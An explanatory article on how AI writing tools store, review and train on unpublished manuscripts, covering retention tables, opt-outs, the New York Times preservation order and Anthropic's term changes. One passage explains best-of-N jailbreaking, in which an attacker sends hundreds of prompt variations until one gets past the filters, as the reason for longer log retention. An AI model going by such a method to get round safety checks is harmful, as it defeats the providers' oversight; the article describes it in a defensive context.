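# Confidentiality of unpublished manuscripts and drafts in AI writing tools

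## What happens to a draft given to an AI tool

An unpublished draft is any text that its author has not released to the public, such as a novel, script, book proposal, scientific paper, proof or grant application. An AI writing tool is any product that edits, summarises, assesses or continues a user's text by sending it to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. The confidentiality problem arises because most of these tools copy the draft to computers that belong to other companies, whereas an offline word processor keeps it on the writer's own machine. What those companies do with the draft depends on the tool, the type of account and the contract.

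### Why drafts stay private

People keep drafts private for different reasons, and the reason determines what kind of exposure would harm them. A publisher or magazine that buys first publication rights pays to be the first to publish the work. An author who has already published the text, even on a free website, may no longer have those rights to sell, and many magazines refuse stories that have appeared anywhere before. Novelists therefore mainly fear the text itself getting out.

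A leak can deprive scientists of priority, the credit for finding something first, even if it contains none of the draft's wording. A rival who learns which question a group is working on, or which method worked, can save months. In *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a Chinese newspaper report on scientists' worries about AI, 张 (2026) describes the precautions of Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster. She now uses AI only to look for errors in code, and she first replaces her parameter and variable names with generic labels so that the code doesn't reveal anything about the experiment.

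To be patentable, an invention must be new on the day the application is filed. In Europe, almost any earlier public disclosure, even by the inventor, defeats the application, while US law allows inventors to file up to one year after their own disclosure. An engineer who wants an AI tool's help wording a patent application therefore has to care who sees the text before filing.

Ghostwriters sign confidentiality agreements, literary agents read manuscripts in trust, and journal reviewers agree to keep papers confidential. Any of them who pastes the text into a chatbot puts someone else's work at risk. 张 reports that Wellcome, a British research charity, and other funders have forbidden their outside reviewers to upload confidential grant applications to AI models.

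### The kinds of tool

With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, one company runs both the chat window and the model. The writer accepts one set of terms, and the draft passes through about as few companies as is possible online.

Assistants inside word processors, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word or Google's Gemini in Docs, often work on a file that is already on the same company's servers. In that case, the assistant mainly changes how the file is used rather than who holds it. But it may also draw on other documents in the account that the writer did not have in mind when asking for help with the draft.

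Fiction-writing apps such as Sudowrite and Novelcrafter mostly rely on language models from larger companies. Each of these companies is a subprocessor, a firm that receives users' text from the app maker so that the app can work. The app maker's cloud host is usually a subprocessor too. Some apps let writers enter a personal key, a kind of password that charges usage to their own account with the model company. That company's terms then apply to them directly.

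Manuscript assessment tools take a whole book and report on its pacing, genre or sales prospects. AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote the text. The person who uploads a draft to either kind of tool is often an agent, a magazine editor or a teacher, and the author may never learn of it.

Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with access to the user's files. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both began as tools for programmers. The user gives the agent access to a folder instead of a single passage. An agent asked to make chapter headings consistent may open everything in the folder, including the notes for the next book and the editor's letter, and whatever it opens becomes part of the model's input.

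A writer can avoid sending a draft to an AI company by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a home computer. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of reporting by Tom Howarth for *Science*, recommends considering this for especially sensitive work, though it takes some technical effort and offers fewer features.

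For all the other tools, the type of account matters as much as the brand. A consumer account is a free or paid personal account on the provider's standard terms. An enterprise account comes under a business contract, usually with a promise not to train on the customer's text. A novelist who pays every month for ChatGPT Plus still has a consumer account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) counts Free, Go, Plus and Pro together as accounts that individuals generally manage. A university researcher may well have both types, and the terms that apply to a draft then depend on which account they use. With an enterprise account, the employer or university that signed the contract may also be able to search and export its members' conversations.

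### One novel, step by step

Suppose a writer finishes a thriller of 90,000 words and uploads it to a fiction app that rents its model.

Besides the novel, the Word file can carry the author's name, an editor's comments and, if someone left change-tracking on, paragraphs the writer deleted months ago. The web page that receives the file may also run other companies' trackers, which are embedded programs that follow visitors around the web. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに打ち明けた相談は“広告トラッカー”に筒抜け？* that researchers at Stony Brook University examined 42 AI chat services and found conversation content and personal information reaching outside firms through trackers. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects the text as it travels between machines, while the trackers run on the page where the user is typing.

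The app maker has to store the novel so that the writer can return to the project later. To answer questions about a long book, the app may also split it into passages and compute an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The app uses these to find relevant passages, such as the scene in which the sister first appears. It may also write summaries of the chapters and characters. A writer who deletes the manuscript cannot see whether the passages, embeddings and summaries derived from it were deleted too.

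Next the writer asks whether the killer's motive holds up. The app assembles a prompt, which consists of its own instructions, the character notes, the relevant passages or the entire book, and finally the question. It sends all this to the model's operator, the company whose machines run the model. That may be the firm that built the model or a cloud company that hosts it. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and English runs at roughly four tokens to three words, so the novel comes to about 120,000. Because the model itself remembers nothing between requests, each new question usually means processing the text afresh. Twenty questions about the full book put some 2.4 million tokens of the writer's prose through the operator's servers. (Operators often keep the processed form of a long text for a short while, to save the cost of computing it again.)

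The operator's servers produce the reply and commonly log both it and the request for a period set in the contract. Automatic safety checks also scan the text, mostly using classifiers, which are smaller programs that score a passage for signs of weapons instructions, child abuse, self-harm and similar content. Thrillers are hard to classify because a detailed chapter about a poisoning can closely resemble a request for advice on poisoning. A high score can block the reply and can also send the chapter to an employee or contractor to read. Feedback buttons are another common way for a chat to reach a human reader.

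Finally, the provider may use the draft to train its models. In a privacy explainer, OpenAI (2025) says it separates ChatGPT conversations from the user's account and filters out identifying information before using them to improve models. It also describes a filter that masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data. De-identification protects someone who has told a chatbot about an illness, but it does much less for a novelist who wants to protect a plot and its sentences, because those remain in the data.

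The app maker could also train on the novel, for instance by adjusting a model to its customers' taste in prose. Its promise not to train on the novel binds the model's operator only if the contract between the two companies imposes the same restriction.

By the evening, there may be copies of the thriller on the writer's laptop, in the app's database and index of passages, in the operator's logs, and in both companies' backups. With an enterprise account, the draft would pass through much the same systems, but under different rules at each one.

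### Answering from a text and training on it

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. When the model answers a question about an unpublished thriller, servers combine the text with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. This calculation doesn't change the weights, so if another customer opens the same app a minute later, the model that replies contains no trace of the book.

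Training changes the weights. In its basic form, a training program shows the model a stretch of the novel and measures how badly the model predicts each next token. Call that error L, and call the weights θ. The program works out in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the error and takes a step that way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; text)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. One novel among millions of documents usually changes the weights very little, but everyone who uses the model afterwards uses the changed weights. Deleting the file from the company's servers does not undo the change.

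Companies can also train models on data derived from a draft. Many chatbots sometimes show two replies and ask which is better. If a writer picks the second version of a paragraph, the company can train a model on that preference even if it never trains on the draft itself.

Users have few good ways to tell whether a tool has stored a draft or used it for training. If a chatbot mentions the heroine's name a week later, the name probably comes from storage rather than training. Several chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes or old conversations and adds them to the input when the same user returns. A chatbot's denial that it has seen the book doesn't prove much either, because models have no reliable record of their training data and a model trained on the draft may not be released for months.

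### Four questions

Four questions cover most of what can happen to the thriller, or to any other draft:

1. Who keeps the draft, in what form and for how long?
2. Who can read it?
3. Does it change a model?
4. Who else can obtain it, whether a subprocessor, an employer, a court, a hacker or the public?

An AI company may store and analyse a draft even if it does not train models on it. OpenAI's free ChatGPT plan for academic researchers is an example. By default, OpenAI does not train models on material that scientists share through the plan, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the scheme by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. But OpenAI did keep the messages and process them for a purpose of its own. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 of the plan's members. A program sorted the messages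 by research activity, such as reading papers or writing code, and the OpenAI team looked only at the resulting labels, so nobody on the team read a draft. OpenAI then published what it had learned about what scientists do.

Nothing suggests that this harmed anyone, and shares of activity across seven broad fields reveal no one's secrets, but finer categories might. In *Science*, Howarth worried about small fields, where a few people who keep asking about one unusual problem stand out. He raised this as a possible route of exposure and had no evidence that any company had used it. Such statistics are harmless to a thriller writer, but if only ten people in the world work on a certain family of enzymes, revealing the topic may be enough to break confidentiality. Research POP notes that agreements may treat de-identified analysis, aggregated information, retention and review as separate matters,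 so a restriction on training does not necessarily prohibit them.

### How many drafts

The best count of ordinary ChatGPT use comes from a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, which covered 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, and writing was the most common work task. In the paper, writing made up 28.1% of all messages, and requests to edit or critique text the user supplied made up 10.6%. At about 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be some 265 million daily requests to edit or critique a user's text.

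Most of those texts were surely emails, essays and memos, and no one has counted how many needed to stay confidential. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the "writing" is work on existing documents, such as shortening, critiquing or translating them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about two-thirds of writing tasks modify text from the user. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages over the year before the study, but total traffic grew several times over, so the number of texts submitted rose. By August 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and writing was still among the three leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's regular usage data exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, so they miss most corporate drafts and much of what agents open.

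*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study done outside the company, classified 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Writing was the largest group of topics, and translation, which usually starts from a text the user already has, was the largest of the finer categories. WildChat users get free access to a chatbot in return for agreeing to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. They may be less guarded than professional novelists, so the pattern may not apply to novelists. Their conversations, including pasted texts, are now in a dataset that other researchers can download.

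Scientists give AI tools more material than most users do. According to 智东西, reading made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages on OpenAI's academic plan, and writing and communication made up 27%. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 million interactions with Gemini, found that scientists' general uses of it included manuscript preparation, analysis and coding.

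Some of these manuscripts were probably other people's. 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that more than a quarter of the scientists on OpenAI's plan used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, called the use of AI in peer review somewhat worrying, since many journals restrict or forbid it. It is hard to establish how many of the scientists were reviewing for a journal and how many were checking their own work, because the OpenAI team kept the messages private, even from itself.

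## How long drafts are kept and who may read them

A provider's retention period is how long it stores a user's text and the model's replies. On many personal accounts the period has no fixed end, so a novelist's chat about a draft chapter stays in the account until the novelist deletes it. The provider then keeps the deleted chat for a further period before erasing it, and may keep some copies on a different schedule. The table gives the rules for the accounts that writers and editors are most likely to have, with the date of each policy where the company provides one.

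| Account type and policy date | Storage period | After the user deletes | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro (autumn 2026) | Until the user deletes; temporary chats up to 30 days | Purge within 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI staff and contractors, for four listed purposes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu (autumn 2026) | Set by the organisation | Purge within 30 days, with exceptions | The organisation, through compliance tools |
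| Claude Free, Pro, Max (undated) | Until the user deletes; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Purge within 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | No rule in the storage policy |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise (undated) | Until the user deletes | Purge within 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | No rule in the storage policy |
| Gemini app, personal (August 2026) | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Chats that reviewers have read: up to 3 years | Google's reviewers and contractors |
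| Gemini in Docs, personal AI plan (undated) | None without the user's permission | Not applicable | Reviewers, if the user joins the Experiments programme |
| Gemini in Docs, business account (October 2026) | 90 days to indefinite, set by administrators | No period stated; administrators can block deletion | Nobody at Google without permission |
| Copilot app, personal (August to November 2026) | No period stated | No period stated | Microsoft reviewers, for safety, legal, product or troubleshooting reasons |
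| Copilot in Word, home plan (undated) | No period stated | No period stated | No separate rule |
| Copilot Chat, work account (undated) | Set by the employer | Employer's policy applies | Employer's auditors and lawyers |

### Chatbots

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats, including archived ones, are kept until the user deletes them. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a writer saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the 30-day limit no longer applies.

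In a business workspace, administrators choose how long drafts are kept. The minimum is 90 days, according to the data statement that OpenAI supplies to Slack, a workplace messaging service that lists ChatGPT among its apps. The editor or postdoc who typed the text may not know what period the administrators chose. Google warns people with work and school Gemini accounts that they may be unable to see how long it keeps their chats.

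How long Anthropic keeps Claude chats depends largely on whether the user lets the company train on them, a choice introduced with its 2025 change of consumer terms. If the user agrees, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. This longer period covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. A writer who has discussed one novel in a single chat for a year, then turns the setting on and asks one more question, may therefore bring the whole conversation under the five-year limit.

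Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, but users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google keeps new chats for 72 hours if the user has turned off the Keep Activity setting, and keeps temporary chats for the same time. It says it needs that time to answer the user, drawing on the last 24 hours of the chat, and to keep a backup in case a system fails.

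Microsoft's older consumer Copilot app stores conversations and uploaded files for 18 months, and those terms still apply to people who have not updated. For the new version, released on 18 August 2026, Microsoft gives no figure and says only that it keeps past conversations so that users can return to them at any time. Microsoft says files from the old app move to OneDrive, its online file storage, where they will presumably stay until someone removes them.

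### Assistants in Docs and Word

When a writer uses an assistant inside a word processor, the new record is the conversation in the side panel, which may contain large parts of the draft.

Google doesn't store the prompts or output of people with a personal AI plan unless they give permission, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. For business customers, Google stores prompts and responses for anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely, as the administrators decide. In a 2025 version of the same policy, Google told business customers that Gemini did not save prompts or responses and that the data disappeared when the session ended. The side panel has since gained a history that lets people return to earlier discussions, which requires storage. Other people working on a shared document cannot see this history. A publisher whose house rules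 rely on the 2025 version would now be wrong about what Google stores.

Individuals can also lose the stricter treatment by joining Google Workspace Experiments, a programme for trying out new features. Google stores data from the programme for 18 months, detached from the user's account, and may keep copies for up to four years if reviewers have read them.

In Word on a home plan, Copilot keeps an activity history of prompts and replies, and Microsoft gives no time limit for keeping it. Copilot draws only on the open file and any other files the user asks it to look at. Word's Copilot history is separate from the main Copilot app's, and Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* lists a different delete button for each. A novelist who clears only one may leave discussion of the novel in the other.

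Work accounts leave the fullest record. Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot for organisations, logs the prompt and the reply in the employer's email platform before the user sees the answer, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*. The log exists for audits and for eDiscovery, the search of electronic records for evidence in a legal dispute. Administrators can search these records and set how long they are kept, as Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* explains. Uploaded files go into the user's work OneDrive. A commissioning editor who pastes an agent's submission into the chat therefore puts it in the company's searchable records, probably without the agent knowing.

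Copilot Chat may also send a few words outside Microsoft's protected environment. When it searches the web, it sends Bing a short query based on the prompt and, if needed, on terms from the uploaded file. Microsoft gives the example of a user who uploads a confidential paper on clean energy and asks whether a company, Fabrikam, has announced something similar. Bing receives "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements", without the user's name or the document. If the topic itself is confidential, as it can be in a small field, the query may reveal it.

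### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal from its systems within 30 days. The user cannot recover it during that time, even through customer support, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. Anthropic says it also removes deleted conversations from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days. The company can therefore still access a deleted draft for up to 30 days after its author loses access.

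ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat, in areas called Library and Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. Files in a project stay until someone deletes the file or the project. OpenAI keeps files uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up by a user for a particular job, for as long as the GPT exists. For organisations that use its compliance tools, OpenAI says its backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days.

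Connected apps also leave copies. If ChatGPT fetches a chapter from Google Drive to answer a question, the chapter's text becomes part of that conversation. Disconnecting Drive prevents further fetching, but the writer has to delete the conversation to remove the text already fetched.

Other copies survive deletion because the company has cut their link to the user. OpenAI exempts chats from deletion if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, and it said in 2025 that it does this to conversations before using them to improve its models. Deleting such a chat removes the copy linked to the author's account, but a de-identified copy may remain. At Anthropic, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a training run already under way.

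If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google doesn't give users a list of these chats.

Safety systems create the records that are kept longest. If a crime writer deletes a Claude chat about a poisoning on 1 March, Anthropic should normally purge it by the end of the month. If an automated check flagged the chapter as a breach of the usage policy, however, Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If the writer clicked the thumbs-up button, Anthropic keeps the data connected with that feedback for five years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for the business version.

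### Writing apps that rent a model

In Sudowrite, Novelcrafter and similar apps, the app maker's policy covers the stored manuscript. The app sends passages to the model company through an API, the channel by which one company's software uses another's, and the model company's rules cover those passages. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the same period for OpenAI's API logs.

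Deleting the project in the app does not remove passages from the model company's logs. The logs expire on their own, up to 30 days after the last question. Because the app keeps sending passages as the work goes on, a novelist who uses it every week for a year will have some of the book in those logs for about thirteen months.

The safety exception also applies to text sent through an app, so if Anthropic's checks flag a passage, the two-year period can apply to it. Anthropic's customer in this case is the app maker, and the writer has no Anthropic account from which to delete the passage, unless they use their own key. An app's assurance that "we don't keep your writing" may be true of the app, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic keeps.

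### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's text after producing the reply, subject to listed exceptions. In OpenAI's version, the company does not log inputs and outputs or keep them as application state, the saved data that lets a later request continue from an earlier one. The company's computers still have to hold the text while they produce the reply.

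"Zero retention" is a term from business contracts. None of the private modes in consumer chatbots qualifies, since OpenAI may hold a temporary chat for 30 days and Google holds one for 72 hours. A zero-retention agreement also binds only the company that agreed not to keep the data, so a fiction app can have one with its model supplier and still store every draft in its own database.

The exact wording of the exceptions matters. Anthropic always reserves the right to keep text when the law requires it or when it needs the text to combat breaches of its usage policy. Some services also store text by design, such as Anthropic's Files API, which keeps documents that customers upload for repeated use.

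A much larger exception has applied to the strongest models since 9 June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps every prompt and output of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them and even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability that Anthropic designates. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Other Claude models stay on the old terms.

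Anthropic stores the text because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look merely odd on its own, and the pattern is visible only when they are compared. The company says that by default none of its staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a safety flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The system deletes the text after 30 days unless it is flagged or must be kept by law.

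The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it burdens a publisher with a zero-retention contract over a danger that has nothing to do with manuscripts. An app maker can switch retention on separately for each workspace, so it can keep its older Claude models at zero retention and put the newest ones in another workspace. The awkward result is that whether the model company stores a chapter depends on which model the writer picked. If the app runs the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored text stays with that cloud company.

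### When people read the text

Most drafts probably never reach a human reader, because there are far too many. The rules decide which ones can.

OpenAI says its staff or contractors may look at user content in its consumer services for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request or fix a product fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it and logs every instance. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

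Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and they write better ones to train the model. The company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. Turning Keep Activity off stops this quality review for future chats, but Google still uses human reviewers to help protect itself, its users and the public. When the setting is on, Google advises users not to enter anything confidential. A literary agent who follows that advice cannot put a client's manuscript into the consumer app on its default settings.

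Sending feedback about an AI tool's reply can also send a writer's draft for human review. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including any uploads, has trained teams review the material, and keeps it for up to three years. A writer who spends a day on a novel in Gemini and then reports one clumsy paragraph therefore submits the whole day's work for review. In the business version, feedback includes the prompt, the reply and the source documents only if the user leaves certain boxes ticked, and Google may keep it for up to 18 months.

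Microsoft draws a similar line between personal and work accounts. It says people may review personal Copilot conversations for safety, legal, product-improvement or troubleshooting reasons. Users of the older app could not opt out of human review, and outside research organisations helped Microsoft examine conversation logs, for instance to study how people look for extremist content. For the workplace product, Microsoft said that abuse monitoring runs in real time and gives the company no standing access to customer data, because it had opted out of the human review that its cloud service normally applies to OpenAI's models.

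Client-side encryption is a stronger protection, because the customer's own devices encrypt the file before Google receives it. Google says that none of its systems or employees has the technical means to open such files. Gemini can't open them either, so it can't help the author with the draft.

Safety checks are the most likely way for fiction to be flagged. Microsoft scans files that people upload to Copilot for text that could relate to illegal activities or malicious code (Microsoft, 2026), and many crime novels contain text that fits that description.

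In a few cases, providers may pass text to the authorities. Microsoft reports all apparent child sexual abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, as US law requires. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its systems route the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A novelist drafting a murder should fall well short of the threshold, though a first-person confession pasted without context may be harder to recognize as fiction than a chapter with a title and a page number.

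### The New York Times and the deleted chats

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. To show how often ChatGPT did so, the newspaper's lawyers wanted records of its responses to users. They worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around the paywall would be most likely to delete their chats.

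On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. From then on, when a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from the user's view as usual, but OpenAI kept it.

OpenAI, which was fighting the order at the time, told its customers that the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, as well as companies using the API without a zero-retention agreement. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were requests under zero-retention terms. The order would therefore have covered a small literary agency's deleted chats on the Team plan, even though Team is a business product. It would also have covered any chapters that users sent through a fiction app on the ordinary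 API.

Judge Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, an exemption the court could have refused. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

Early objections to the order failed. Judge Wang denied a ChatGPT user's request to join the case. The user had called the order a mass surveillance programme, and she answered that a company keeping its own records for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. In late June the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's appeal. The parties then reached an agreement, which Judge Wang approved in October. According to an update OpenAI posted on 22 October 2025, its duty to keep new data had ended on 26 September.

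OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of already saved user data from April to September 2025 because The New York Times still demanded it. The set excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI said it would not give it to the newspaper or the court "at this time".

OpenAI had not strictly broken its 30-day deletion promise, which had always made an exception for legal obligations. But that exception, which reads like boilerplate, ended up covering most of the product's users for more than four months, and no setting in a consumer account could have kept a draft out of it. A company can keep a promise to delete only if nobody with the power to stop it objects, so a writer who deleted a manuscript in February 2025 was better off than one who did so in June.

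The logs that the newspaper's lawyers did win were chats that OpenAI had stored in the ordinary course of business. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of these conversations, de-identified and randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but then wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that bore on the case. It argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the newspaper's claims. The plaintiffs replied that they needed the whole sample to measure what share of conversations involved copying, and to test OpenAI's defence that ordinary use of ChatGPT is fair use.

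Judge Wang refused to reconsider the order in December, and Judge Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users have a privacy interest in their conversations, but thought it weaker than that of people whose phones the government has tapped, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also relied on the safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts who may see the logs and what they may do with them.

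Removing names does little to protect a novelist here, as with training data. If one of the 20 million conversations contains an unfinished book, the other side's lawyers and experts could read its chapters.

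## When drafts are used for training and what opting out covers

On most consumer accounts, the AI company may train its models on the user's text unless the user opts out by changing a setting. How much this protects a draft depends on what the company counts as training and which conversations the setting covers.

### What "improving the model" can mean

Companies usually write that they use content to "improve" their models or services. The most direct way to do that is to add conversations to the training data. OpenAI says it may use prompts, replies and other content, such as images and files, from its consumer services. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the material it uses from Claude includes the entire conversation and any custom writing style the user has set up. The replies matter as much as the prompts because developers who train a chatbot on example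 conversations commonly adjust the weights only to predict the replies. If a novelist pastes in a chapter and asks for a tighter version, the reply contains most of the chapter, so training on it pushes the model towards producing the novelist's own prose.

Ratings work differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company first trains a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score, r. If a writer preferred reply A to reply B, the company adjusts the reward model to raise this probability:

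P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

OpenAI then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. It gets this kind of feedback from hired trainers, outside testers, employees, and users whose settings allow it. The company needs the chapter to compute the scores because the chapter is part of the prompt, but the chatbot mainly learns which sorts of edits people like.

A company can also make new training material from a conversation. It could turn a mathematician's question about a stuck lemma into an exercise with a checkable answer, or summarize the kinds of plot problem that novelists bring. The draft's central problem would then reach the training data, even if its wording never did. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The programmer Simon Willison complains about this vagueness in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), written after OpenAI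 said it could not rule out that de-identified data "derived from" two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

Some training improves safety filters rather than the chatbot. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its checks to train the models its safety team uses to detect abuse. If a chapter about a poisoning is flagged by mistake, it could be used to train a classifier about poisonings.

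### The Stanford study

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University compared the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI by analysing 28 of the companies' documents. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices that new users see. They classified the passages by hand because they did not consider language models reliable enough, and a second team member checked each classification.

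The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on their users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". The study's comparison table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". The researchers included Anthropic among the six because it announced a change of terms shortly before publication. The study covers only what the companies said they might do, and outsiders cannot see how much chat text they actually train on.

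The rules on uploaded files matter most to someone with a manuscript. Under the terms of May 2025, Google could train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded their contents, so a writer using Copilot would have done better to attach a chapter than to paste it. King and colleagues describe OpenAI's policy on files as permitting training in one place and as unspecified in another. OpenAI's current help pages include files among the content it may use for training.

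King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to establish how the company treats chats. Business customers were generally excluded from training unless they opted in, which they describe as a two-tiered system. King and colleagues also criticise the label on OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty for turning it off. The default setting probably matters more than the label, because most people never change defaults. An editor who pastes an author's chapter into a personal account may permit training on it by leaving the settings unchanged.

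### Defaults in late 2026

In September 2026, Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers opt-outs for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok.

The table below draws on the companies' current terms for ChatGPT, Claude and their APIs, and on a summary of Gemini's controls by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The entries for Copilot, Meta AI and Nova come from King and colleagues and describe the situation in May 2025, so some details may have changed.

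| Account | Training on chats by default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request in OpenAI's privacy portal |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | The organisation can choose to share data |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Choose at sign-up or in privacy settings |
| Claude for Work | No | The customer can choose to share data |
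| Gemini, personal | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity |
| Copilot, personal | Yes, except the contents of uploaded files | Opt out in settings |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route |
| Amazon Nova | Apparently | No route stated |
| OpenAI and Anthropic APIs | No | The API customer can choose to share data |

When a fiction app uses another company's model, the app maker's terms cover training on the manuscript, and the model company's terms cover training on the passages the app sends it, as with storage. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on those passages.

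The app maker can change that default without its users' involvement. OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, evaluation data, or inputs and outputs, for a single project or a whole organisation, and it may train models on what they share. Writers who use the app have no setting to control this. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for its business products. If a customer submits feedback or reports a bug, Anthropic may train on the chats concerned. A developer who reports a faulty reply may therefore also send Anthropic a writer's chapter.

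An app maker's promise that "we never train on your writing" therefore covers only the app maker. The promise would be more useful if the app maker also said that it has not turned on data sharing with any supplier and that its contracts forbid suppliers from training on users' writing.

A writer's ChatGPT opt-out does not apply to text sent through a writing app. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that the company processes for API customers, because separate agreements with those customers govern it. A novelist who connects a writing app to OpenAI with a personal API key becomes an API customer. By default, OpenAI does not train on text sent this way, but it can train on text entered into the same novelist's ChatGPT Plus account.

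### Anthropic's change of terms

Before the autumn of 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other large chatbot companies, promised not to train on users' prompts or replies unless its safety checks flagged the conversation, the user reported it to the company, or the user explicitly opted in.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code when people use it through those accounts (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The company asked users to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, which it said would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help its safety systems catch scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations.

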